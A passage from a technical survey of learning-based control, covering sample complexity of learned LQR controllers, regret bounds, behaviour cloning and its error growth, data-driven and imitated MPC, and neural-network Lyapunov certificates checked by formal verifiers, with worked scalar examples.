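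Both thresholds are far below the estimation error that the scalar loop can tolerate. If the estimates are 1.2 and 1, the certainty-equivalent gain of 0.79 stabilises every plant whose parameters are each within 0.33 of them. A gain of 1.2 allows the largest errors, up to 0.45. The robust design does tolerate larger errors than certainty equivalence, as the theorems imply, but the theorems exaggerate the difference.

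In simulation, Dean and colleagues tried a compromise that minimises the cost on the estimated model instead of the certified cost, and keeps robust stability only as a constraint. This reduced the excess cost by nearly a factor of ten. Mania, Tu and Recht point out that the constraint no longer binds when the estimation error is small, so the design becomes certainty equivalence. The constraint still guards against instability when the error is large. This version looks like the one an engineer should use, but Dean and colleagues had no bound on its cost.

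The quadratic rate also holds for LQG, where the controller receives only noisy, partial measurements. These measurements are the same whichever coordinates are used for the plant's state, so the theorem requires estimates that are accurate up to a rotation of the state, including an estimate of the Kalman filter's gain. The required accuracy also depends on how quickly the optimal loop and its filter settle. This makes learning difficult for fragile plants like Doyle's, consistent with the 2026 lower bound described earlier.

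### Learning while in control

An *online* learner controls the plant while learning about it, with no separate experimental phase, and theorists judge it by its regret. As Simchowitz and Foster recount, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári showed in 2011 that regret proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors, is possible after T steps. Their algorithm keeps a confidence set of plants and acts as if the most favourable plant in the set were the real one. The cost is low if this assumption is right; otherwise the outcome contradicts it and the set shrinks. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the most favourable plant, and the regret bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

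Certainty equivalence with added noise turned out to do as well with much less effort. Let s² be the variance of the noise that the learner adds to its actions. The noise costs about s² per step, or T·s² in total, and leaves a model error of about 1/(s·√T). If the excess cost per step is proportional to the model error, as in the robust bound, the regret is about

√T/s + T·s²

which is smallest when s² is about T^(−1/3). The regret is then about T^(2/3). With the quadratic rate, the first term becomes 1/s². The best noise variance is about 1/√T, and the regret is about √T. Over a million steps, leaving constants aside, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

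Simchowitz and Foster refined this method. Their algorithm runs in periods that double in length, and after each one it refits the model, computes the LQR gain for the new estimate and reduces the exploration noise. For a plant with d_x states and d_u actuators, the regret grows as √(d_u²·d_x·T), again up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

Logarithmic regret is impossible here, although many researchers had hoped for it because the cost is quadratic and learners achieve it in many simpler problems with similar costs. The scalar plant shows why. Suppose the learner already applies the optimal gain of 0.79 and adds no noise. From the recordings, the learner can then determine only a − 0.79·b, the factor by which the loop multiplies the state. A plant with a = 1.28 and b = 1.1 has the same factor, 0.41, so it produces the same recordings, but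 its optimal gain is 0.82. To tell the two plants apart, the learner has to deviate from the gain it estimates to be best.

Let D be the sum of the squared deviations over T steps. The deviations add about D to the regret and reduce the squared error in b to about 1/D. This error adds about 1/D to the regret at each step, or T/D in total. The sum D + T/D is at least 2√T. So good control produces poor data, much as a constant command did in the adaptive autopilot. Simchowitz and Foster prove the bound locally. For every plant outside some degenerate cases, every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some nearby plant.

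The upper bound assumes that the algorithm is given a stabilising gain, which it relies on until its first estimates are accurate enough. The quality of this gain affects only the smaller terms in the regret, but an unstable plant needs one. With a = 1.2 and no control, a deviation of 1 grows to more than 80 million in 100 steps. Dean and colleagues avoid the problem by resetting the plant after a few steps, which is impossible with an aircraft in flight. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) is a recent attempt to remove the assumption.

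Knowing a stabilising gain also limits what the plant can be. If b = 1 and the gain k = 1 stabilises the loop, then a must lie between 0 and 2. The learning theorist therefore also starts from an uncertainty set, but specifies it through a controller.

### Plants that need exponentially more data

The bounds above can be worse in high dimensions than their polynomial dependence on the number of states suggests, because they also contain quantities such as p and λ, which for some plants change exponentially with the dimension.

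A *chain of integrators* is a standard example of a plant that is hard to control. Each state adds up the next one, as position adds up velocity and velocity adds up acceleration, and the single actuator drives only the last state:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t), …, xₙ(t+1) = xₙ(t) + u(t)

With unit weights on every state and on the action, a disturbance of 1 at the actuator leads to a future cost of at least 1.6 for one integrator, 4.6 for a chain of two, 10.3 for three and about 600 for nine, even if the engineer knows the plant exactly. In long chains, each additional integrator multiplies this minimum by about 1.9.

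The *controllability index* of a linear system is the number of steps the actuators need before they can influence every direction of the state. It equals 1 if every state has its own actuator, and n for a chain of n states with a single actuator. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that for some classes of systems with fewer actuators than states, both the data needed to find a stabilising controller and the regret grow exponentially with the state dimension. Under additional assumptions that keep the systems away from uncontrollability, both grow at most exponentially with the controllability index.

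Learning the matrices can be exponentially hard as well. Take a chain with weak links instead of integrators, in which each state passes on only a tenth of its value. The actuator sets xₙ, and the last link is

x₁(t+1) = θ·x₂(t) + w(t)

with θ unknown and a disturbance of standard deviation 1 that acts only on x₁. Actions of standard deviation 1 reach x₂ with a size of 0.1^(n−2), so a typical error of 0.1 in θ takes about 100^(n−1) steps. That is 100 steps for two states and 100 million for five. If similar disturbances acted on every state, they would excite x₂ directly and a few hundred steps would do.

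Tsiamis and Pappas prove in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) that some classes of linear systems have exponential sample complexity, and they sort classes of systems by controllability index. They leave open whether the plain chain of integrators is one of the hard cases. In that chain, the effect of an action accumulates over time instead of fading, which makes the system harder to control but easier to identify.

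Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, connect these difficulties in one lower bound on the excess cost of controllers designed from recorded data. The bound is a condition number of the plant divided by the product of the number of data points and a signal-to-noise ratio. The condition number grows with the Riccati solution and with the variance of the state under the optimal policy. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how strongly the exploratory actions and the disturbances excite the state.

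Their scalar example has a = 1 − γ and b = γ. As γ goes to zero, the plant returns to its target more slowly and the actuator loses influence. The optimal gain stays near 0.41 but becomes very sensitive to errors in b. For a fixed small error in b, making γ ten times smaller raises the excess cost about a thousandfold. The lower bound also goes to infinity, so the difficulty comes from the plant and no algorithm can remove it.

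The lower bound is much smaller for plants whose condition numbers don't grow with the dimension. It is proportional to the number of states times the number of actuators, divided by the number of data points. Certainty equivalence matches this bound whenever there are no more actuators than states.

### Controllers computed directly from recordings

*Direct data-driven control* computes a controller from the recordings without first estimating A and B. Its guarantees involve no probability, whereas those of the methods above hold with a stated probability. For linear plants, Schoellig and colleagues list two conditions, a rank condition on the data and, for robust designs, a bound on the noise.

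Let the columns of X, U and X⁺ contain the recorded states, the actions and the states that followed. Without noise, X⁺ = A·X + B·U. The rank condition is that X stacked on U has full row rank, so that the recordings cover every combination of state and action. It is the same condition that makes the inverse in the least-squares formula exist. Suppose that a matrix Y makes S = X·Y symmetric and gives the matrix

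[S, X⁺·Y; (X⁺·Y)ᵀ, S]

only positive eigenvalues. Then the policy u = −K·x with K = −U·Y·S⁻¹ stabilises the plant. The reason is that X⁺·Y = (A − B·K)·S, so the eigenvalue condition makes xᵀS⁻¹x a Lyapunov function for the closed loop. Computers can search for Y efficiently, and neither A nor B appears in the search. With exact data, however, the engineer could just as well solve for A and B, so the advantage has to come from how the method treats noise.

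Two recordings of the scalar plant both start at x = 1. With u = 0 the next state is 1.25, and with u = −1 it is 0.17. The engineer knows that the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 in size. Under the gain k = 0.8, the action at x = 1 is −0.8, which is 0.2 times the first recorded action plus 0.8 times the second. Since the plant is linear, the next state without a disturbance is the same weighted average of the recorded outcomes, 0.386, with an error of at most 0.1. The loop therefore multiplies the state by a factor between 0.286 and 0.486 for every plant that could have produced these data, so the two recordings are enough to prove stability with no failure probability.

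The proof holds only if the noise bound is correct. Dean and colleagues assume Gaussian disturbances, which have no maximum size, so no bound is certain to hold. If a real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, the set of plants that fit the data may exclude the true plant. The engineer finds out only if no plant fits the data. Assuming too large a bound reduces performance and eventually makes the design impossible. In the example, no fixed gain passes the test once the assumed bound exceeds 0.83.

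More data also affects the two methods differently. Suppose an unnoticed offset adds 0.1 to every recording at x = 1 with u = 0, so the result is always 1.3. A statistician who assumes disturbances with mean zero averages a thousand such recordings and gets a narrow confidence interval around 1.3, which excludes the true a of 1.2. The worst-case set runs from 1.2 to 1.4 and still contains the true value, but repeating the experiment never narrows it. If the disturbances are independent with mean zero, averaging makes use of that fact, which the worst-case set ignores. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which assumption about the noise is easier to defend for a given machine.

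When the sensors don't measure the whole state, *Willems' lemma* takes the place of the rank condition. Jan Willems and his co-authors published it in 2005. It applies to windows of L consecutive actions and measurements from a controllable linear plant with n states. If the recorded actions are persistently exciting of order L + n, the possible windows are exactly the weighted sums of recorded windows. One such recording without noise therefore replaces the model. For one actuator, two states and windows of ten steps, 23 recorded steps can be enough.

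MPC can use this directly. At every step, the controller computes weights that minimise the control objective over the rest of the window, subject to their mixture matching the most recent measurements, which determine the unmeasured state. With noise, the correspondence is no longer exact, because mixtures of noisy windows can produce trajectories that the plant cannot follow, and the optimiser will select one of these if it gives a lower objective value. Practical versions therefore penalise large weights, which is why Schoellig and colleagues list suitable tuning of this penalty among the requirements, along with a long enough horizon. The error bounds on the predictions then depend on the size of the noise.

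For nonlinear plants, the direct method requires a set of basis functions, such as x and x³, whose weighted sum describes the dynamics. The guarantee then usually covers a region of attraction instead of the whole state space. Suppose the scalar plant also has the term 0.1·x³ and the policy is still −0.79·x. The closed loop maps x to 0.41·x + 0.1·x³, which shrinks the state only while |x| is below about 2.4. With the right basis functions, an engineer can compute such a region from data. If the set omits a term, the noise bound has to cover that term's effect, which grows with the state.

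## Copying an expert controller from demonstrations

Every method in the previous section needed a cost to minimise or a target to reach. Some tasks, such as hanging a tool on a hook, are easier to demonstrate than to describe with a good cost. In *behaviour cloning*, an engineer records the states and actions of an expert and trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. The expert can be a person operating a robot, or a controller such as MPC that is too slow to run on the machine.

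A generalisation bound can limit the policy's error on the states the expert visits. But once the policy acts, its errors lead it to other states, which is the distribution shift described in the first section.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the expert chooses from a finite set of actions, and the learned policy chooses a different one with probability ε at each step on the expert's states. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits exactly the expert's states, so the probability that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε. After that, the learner may be in states the expert never visited, and in the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step. The excess cost is therefore at most

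ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T·(T + 1)/2

which is of order ε·T². With ε = 0.001, the bound is 5 for a task of 100 steps and 20 for one of 200. A classifier with the same error rate makes an average of 0.1 mistakes on 100 photographs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing in 2010 that this quadratic growth really occurs, even in problems with only three states.

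The DAgger algorithm, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, reduces the bound by training on states the learner itself reaches. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data set. Now let ε be the error rate on the learner's states, and let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Handing control to the expert one step later adds at most one wrong action, followed by expert control, so it raises the cost by at most ε·μ on average. Over T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most μ·ε·T. With ε = 0.001 and μ = 3, that is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, however, μ is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

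People are hard to use as experts here because they have to say what they would have done in thousands of states that the learner reached. A model predictive controller (MPC) can compute its action for any state. *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (2022) uses this property and trains the learner to imitate a robust MPC, so that the closed loop tolerates some of the remaining imitation error.

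### Incremental stability

A learned torque almost never equals the expert's torque exactly, so with continuous actions there is no point in counting mistakes. It matters more whether small differences in the action lead to small differences in the state. A system is *incrementally stable* if any two of its trajectories converge when they receive the same inputs. The exponential version requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two trajectories x and x′ with inputs u and u′,

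|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C·ρᵗ·|x(1) − x′(1)| + C·Σ ρ^(t−k)·|u(k) − u′(k)|

where the sum runs over k from 1 to t. Input-to-state stability limits the distance from a target. Here the comparison is between two trajectories, which suits imitation because the expert may be going anywhere.

Take the scalar plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) with an expert that applies u = −k·x, and suppose the learner's action always differs from this by at most ε. The gap d between the two trajectories then satisfies

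|d(t+1)| ≤ |a − k|·|d(t)| + ε

The error acts like the bounded disturbance in the first section, so with a = 1.2 and k = 0.79 the gap never exceeds 1.7ε. If the loop instead multiplied the gap by 1.1 at each step, the gap could reach about 1,160ε after 50 steps and 138,000ε after 100.

This calculation assumes that the error stays below ε in every state the learner reaches, which demonstrations don't guarantee. Suppose every demonstration starts at the target, x = 0. The expert has nothing to correct, so the recordings contain only zeros, and a policy that always outputs u = 0 copies them perfectly. However, the learner's loop isn't incrementally stable, although the expert's is. If a disturbance pushes the state to 0.001, the plant multiplies the deviation by 1.2 at each step, and it exceeds 1 after 38 steps.

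If the learner's own loop is incrementally stable, its imitation errors don't compound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the excess cost is then at most C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total imitation error on the expert's states, where L limits how steeply the learned policy varies. The bound assumes that the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit of state or action. For the scalar loop with a gain of 0.79, the factor is 4.7, however long the task lasts. But an engineer who doesn't know the plant can't check whether the learner's loop is incrementally stable.

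### An exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and his co-authors also prove that no way of using the demonstrations can always avoid this, even under assumptions that seem to favour the learner. The plant and the expert are smooth and noise-free, and the expert is deterministic. The plant is exponentially incrementally stable, both on its own and in closed loop with the expert. The learner receives n demonstrations but doesn't know the plant.

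They call a policy *simple* if its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise in the action has the same distribution in every state. In their family of problems, the imitation error on the expert's states can shrink as a power of n. Call this error ε_n. Every algorithm that returns simple policies nevertheless has, on some problem in the family, an excess cost of at least the order of

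1.05ᵀ·ε_n

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning and methods that first infer the expert's reward, as long as they don't interact further with the plant.

The proof uses a pair of plants with two states each. For one choice of the constants, the first plant is

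x₁(t+1) = 1.125·x₁(t) + 0.1875·x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = −0.1875·x₁(t) + 0.75·x₂(t) + u₂(t)

and the second is

x₁(t+1) = −0.969·x₁(t) + 0.1875·x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.75·x₂(t) + u₂(t)

In the demonstrations x₁ is zero, and the expert keeps it there with u₁ = −0.1875·x₂, which cancels the influence of x₂. Both plants produce identical recordings. A learner that copies this action must also choose how to respond to x₁, say by adding a·x₁ to u₁, but the recordings contain no information about a. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.125 + a in the first plant and by a − 0.969 in the second. These factors always differ by 2.09, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. For any a, a small error in x₁ grows by at least 4.7% a step in one of the plants. Both plants would be stable with no action, the first because of the influence of x₂ that the expert cancels, but a learner that applied none would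 copy the expert badly. The full construction adds a nonlinear region where the learner inevitably makes a small error in x₁.

For plants that are unstable without control, the lower bound grows as 2ᵀ and holds for every algorithm, including those whose policies are random or use memory. The construction behind this bound needs more states for longer tasks, but only 43 for 100 steps.

In simulations of the stable construction, the imitation error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while the closed-loop deviation rose. An engineer who chose among the training checkpoints by validation error would therefore have picked a bad one. Purely random actions kept x₁ closer to zero than any learned policy, but they look good here only because the plant is stable by itself and the comparison ignores x₂.

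### Which learners escape

A plant with an unknown sign, x(t+1) = ±1.2·x(t) + u(t), illustrates how to avoid this problem. No policy u = k·x with a fixed k stabilizes the plant for both signs, because the loop factor is k + 1.2 or k − 1.2, and one of these is always outside the stable range. A policy that alternates between −1.2·x and 1.2·x brings the state to zero within two steps whatever the sign, and the state grows at most 2.4-fold before then. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the previous step. A policy that picks between the two actions at random also succeeds eventually, since each step has an even chance of bringing the state to zero. None of these three policies is simple in the sense above.

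Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the success of *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Engineers usually justify these policies by pointing to the variety in human demonstrations, but in the simulations the policies also imitated a deterministic expert better than ordinary regression did. This evidence is preliminary, and the proofs that exponential error growth can be avoided concern this particular construction. Ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid exponential error growth, even on an unstable plant, if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

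### Results with little dependence on the horizon

Foster and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion a year earlier. For a deterministic expert, the main idea is to treat a whole demonstration as one example. Consider a candidate policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a run with probability p. It agrees with n independent demonstrations with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are M candidates and the expert is one of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that agrees with all the data has

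p ≤ ln(M/δ)/n

For a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, p is at most 1.8%, regardless of the length of a run. The excess cost is at most p times the largest possible cost of a run. If each step can cost up to 1, this bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The full theorem also covers experts that choose their actions randomly, with a loss that penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The improvement requires the same policy to act at every step, and the quadratic dependence remains if a separate policy is learned for each step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with the horizon.

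The argument depends on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner with n exact samples of a function of limited slope can reduce its error to about 1/n and still have zero probability of matching the function exactly at a new point. With continuous actions, p is therefore 1 in general, and the bound no longer limits the cost. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error remains and feedback can amplify it. Good results on the walking robot, which has continuous actions, don't contradict the lower bound, because that bound concerns the worst plant in a family.

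### Several actions at a time

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one measurement, and the robot carries them out before measuring again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can help, even though control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback.

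The plant x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t) is stable on its own. Suppose a learner's model of it has the wrong sign on the first term. The learner applies u = 0.4·x, and its model predicts that each state will be −0.5 times the last. If the learner measures the state at every step, the state is actually multiplied by 1.3 each time, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.54 in 24 steps. If it instead plans chunks of eight actions from one measurement, the actions are that measured state times 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and so on. These wrong actions quickly become small, and the plant's own stability shrinks the deviation that remains. Each chunk multiplies the deviation by 0.55, so it falls to 0.00017 after 24 steps. Even chunks of two are enough for convergence.

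Zhang and colleagues prove this for nonlinear plants that are incrementally stable without control. The planned actions must come from a policy that stabilises some imagined plant, which need not resemble the real one. If the chunks are longer than a threshold that grows only logarithmically with the constants of the problem, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most the imitation error times a constant that doesn't depend on T.

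They tested the idea on a version of the difficult plant described above, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶, but the single-action policy's error still grew exponentially in closed loop. Chunking reduced this growth. On a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate much more than only predicting longer ones. The success rate fell when the chunks became too long. At 20 actions per second, the policy can't correct the arm for 1.6 seconds while it executes a chunk of 32.

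The arm's policy outputs desired positions, and a fast low-level controller tracks them, so the arm and controller together form a stable plant for the policy to control. The Half-Cheetah has no such controller in its standard form, and chunking made its performance much worse. On a plant that multiplies deviations by 1.2 each step, a disturbance early in an eight-step chunk grows about fourfold before the policy can respond.

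### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Unstable plants require a different way of collecting demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the plant executes them, but record the actions the expert intended. In the earlier example, where every demonstration starts at x = 0, the noise pushes the state away from zero and the expert pushes it back with u = −0.79·x. A single noisy run is then enough to recover the gain exactly, because the recorded actions contain no noise.

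The noise enters through the same actuators as the learner's future mistakes, so it pushes the state furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow most. The learner needs little information about the other directions, so the condition on the data is weaker than persistent excitation, which requires variation in every direction.

Half of the demonstrations should be free of noise, because with many actuators almost all the noisy states lie at some distance from the expert's normal path, and a policy can fit them perfectly but still be wrong on the path. If the plant and the expert are smooth and their closed loop is incrementally stable, training on this mixture keeps the total squared deviation to at most of order T/σ² times the imitation error, where σ is the size of the noise. More noise therefore lowers this bound, up to a limit set by how sharply the plant and the policies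 curve.

The Half-Cheetah experiments used 300-step tasks and noise levels from 0 to 1. At level 1, the noise changed each of the six actions by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Sufficiently large noise improved the policies about as much as DAgger did, although DAgger spread its demonstrations over five rounds of interaction. Policies performed disastrously when trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones. The share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. For a simulated humanoid, the noise had to stay at 0.25 or below, because too much noise makes the robot fall over. Real robots have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for delicate manipulation.

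### A neural network in place of MPC

These theorems don't fit an MPC expert well, because its action can change direction abruptly where a limit becomes active. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) makes the expert smooth by replacing the hard limits with penalties that rise steeply near them. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, instead design an expert that tolerates imitation error, then test whether the copy stays within the tolerance.

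Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two states and an unstable operating point, which the controller regulates through a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The MPC plans 180 steps of 0.1 seconds and is designed to tolerate a difference of up to η = 0.0051 between the planned and applied flow at every step. To leave room for the resulting deviations, it tightens its limits progressively along the plan, by about 27% at the end. Computing one action took 0.71 seconds on average, about seven times the length of a step. A small neural network, trained on 1.6 million examples of the MPC's actions, took 3 milliseconds.

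Hertneck and colleagues prove that if the error never exceeds η, the loop stays within all its limits and converges to a small region around the target, where a simple linear controller can take over. The proof covers every admissible starting state and every sequence of errors within the tolerance, but it assumes that the model of the reactor is exact.

They have no proof that the network's error stays below η everywhere. Instead, they started 34,980 simulated runs from random admissible states, with the network in control, and compared its action with the MPC's at every state on the way. A run passed if the error stayed below η throughout, and 99.87% of them did. Each run counts as one independent example, however many steps it has, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For 99% confidence, the margin is

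√(ln(2/0.01)/(2·34,980)) = 0.0087

so the true pass rate is at least 99%. Because the network itself was in control, the test used the states that it really visits, which a test on the expert's recordings would not have done.

The combined guarantee is that, with 99% confidence over the validation runs, the loop is stable and respects its limits from at least 99% of starting states drawn in the same way. It may fail from some of the rest. A run that fails the test may still be stable, because the proof gives only a sufficient condition.

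The procedure allows an engineer to keep adding runs until the test passes. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the number of runs is fixed in advance, so repeated checks weaken the stated confidence, and here the test only just passed. The conclusion still holds because the inequality gives a loose bound when almost every run succeeds. With about 45 failures in 34,980 runs, an exact binomial calculation puts the failure rate below 0.2% at the same confidence.

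The tolerance η makes the method practical. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on this reactor, which no network could achieve. Their procedure still took about 500 hours on a desktop computer for a plant with two states.

### Counting successes

For a robot that learned from human demonstrations, there is usually no MPC to compare with and no proven tolerance, so engineers count how often the robot completes the task. The statistics are the same as for the reactor, but physical trials are much more expensive than simulated ones, so engineers run fewer of them.

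Even in simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested each trained model on the tool-hanging task only 50 times. If a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 independent runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 66% to 90%, so another policy that succeeds in 45 of 50 may be no better. An engineer needs about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure.

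Running one trained network more times can't show whether its training method is better, because every run shares the chance effects of a single training run. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained several networks for each setting, three on the arm and five on the Half-Cheetah. If a robot passes 299 trials with one set of tools, that result doesn't bound its failure rate with another set.

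## Neural-network controllers with proofs of stability

Test runs like those on the chemical reactor can put an upper bound on how often a controller fails, but they can't rule out failure from particular starting states. A Lyapunov function can prove stability from every starting state in a region, so several research groups now train a policy u = π(x) together with a Lyapunov function V for the closed loop. V is usually a neural network, and π often is too.

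Older search methods restrict the Lyapunov function V to polynomials that are sums of squares, which can't be negative. But Chang, Roohi and Gao point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions.

The Lyapunov conditions, including the decrease of V, must be proved for the whole region, because a test at sampled states can miss violations. If V fails to decrease on 0.01% of the region, a test at 10,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing that part. A trajectory that enters it may never leave, for instance because the plant has a second resting point there.

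### Training on counterexamples

Chang and colleagues divide the work between a *learner* and a *falsifier*:

1. The learner starts with some random states, a random network for V, and the LQR gain for the plant's linear approximation near the target.
2. It adjusts V and the policy by gradient descent to reduce the violations at those states. The loss adds up how far V is below zero, how fast V increases, and the square of V at the target.
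3. The falsifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and trains again. If it proves that there is none, the procedure ends with a certificate.

For a pendulum balanced upright, the conditions held throughout a disc of radius 6 in angle and angular velocity. The sum-of-squares method gave a region of attraction of 1.75 by 1.2. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a trajectory can leave the disc while V decreases, so the certified region is the largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the disc. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than those for LQR.

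The policies were almost always linear, so the neural network usually served only as the certificate. Two of the four examples, a hovering fan with six states and a two-link robot with four, also passed only after the researchers slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in the solver. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) later used neural networks for both the policy and the certificate.

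The falsifier also ignores a small ball around the target, where V and its rate of change are nearly zero and rounding errors matter. Chang and colleagues call deviations of this size physically insignificant. But for the two-link robot, by their formula, the ball has a radius of 0.1, while the verified domain has a radius of only 0.5.

A proof that excludes a small ball around the target can miss a fault inside it. *LLM2Cert* (2026) revisits a published vehicle-like example in which the action must equal exactly 1 at the target for the plant to stay there. The published policy was 5·tanh(q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + b), which equals 1 at the target only if b is about 0.203, and *LLM2Cert* reports that the target wasn't a resting point. The original proof was valid but didn't detect this because it covered only distances of 0.1 to 0.8 from the target.

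Engineers can treat the region around the target separately, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does for an iron ball held at a set height. A solver proved the decrease condition outside that region. Near the target, the linear approximation of the closed loop was stable, with deviations that shrink at least as fast as e^(−7.4t).

### How verifiers cover infinitely many states

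Chang and colleagues use dReal, a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers, to search a region for a state where V is not positive or does not decrease. If dReal finds that no such state exists, V is positive and decreases at every state in the region. Otherwise, it returns a state that satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula. This state may not violate the original conditions on V, in which case it adds some training time but can't produce a false certificate.

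The search works on boxes of states. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), the policy u = −0.8·x and V = |x|. For positive x, the verifier has to show that

1.2·x − 0.8·x − x < 0

On the box from 1 to 2, the simplest method bounds each term separately. The first is at most 2.4, the second at most −0.8 and the third at most −1, so the sum is at most 0.6. This bound is inconclusive, although the true value is never above −0.6. The verifier therefore splits the box, and succeeds with three smaller ones, from 1 to 1.25, from 1.25 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2. A box passes only if its upper end is less than 1.5 times its lower end, so covering the range from 1 down to 0.01 takes 12 boxes, and reaching zero would take infinitely many. This is another reason to leave out a ball around the target.

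A better method tracks how the terms depend on x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how their verifier does this by *linear bound propagation*. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines, then combines these lines backwards through the computation into a single linear bound in x. In the example, the three terms combine to −0.6·x, and one box is enough.

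Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2, and the upper line is 0.5 too high at z = 0. If the verifier splits the box so that z is positive in one half and negative in the other, the bounds become exact. Repeated splitting combined with bounding is called *branch and bound*. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries one bound for the whole box, and only then splits the box, processing tens of thousands of smaller boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time before finishing, it reports "unknown", meaning the loop may or may not be stable.

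High-dimensional systems are hard to verify because they require so many boxes. If the bounds are tight enough only on boxes 1/64 as wide as the region, a system with two states needs about 4,000 boxes, one with four needs 17 million and one with six needs 69 billion. Real verifiers need fewer because they discard large boxes early and split along the direction that matters most, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the number of states.

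### A condition that is easier to prove

Some of the difficulty came from asking for too much. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box and then looked for the largest set V < ρ inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require instead that every state x in the box satisfy one of two conditions:

- V(x) is at least ρ, or
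- the next state is in the box and its value of V is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

The certified region consists of the states in the box with V < ρ. A trajectory that starts there can't leave, since the next state stays in the box and has a lower V. The certificate doesn't constrain the behavior of states with larger V. The set V < ρ can extend beyond the box, which the older method doesn't allow.

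Yang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·u(t), where x has two components, u = −x, and the Lyapunov function V is the squared distance from the target. Every trajectory that starts in the square where both components lie between −1 and 1 stays in the square and converges to the target, but the older method certifies only the largest disk inside the square, which covers 79% of its area. With six components, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box, and with eight it would fill 1.6%.

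They also build the easier conditions into the networks. The policy subtracts its own output at the target and adds the correct resting action, so the target is always a resting point. V is a sum of absolute values that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights. During training, a fast gradient search finds the counterexamples, and the slow verifier runs only after training.

The same approach covers *output feedback*, where the policy has only partial measurements. A second network then estimates the state, and V depends on both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the dimension of the proof. The verification times were:

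| Plant | Dimension of the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, six distance readings | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum with only an angle sensor had a motor limited to a third of the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so the motor could hold it still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Earlier studies allowed motor torque of 8.15 times gravity's torque on a horizontal pendulum. The older condition did not work for either quadrotor, because the gradient search kept finding counterexamples during training.

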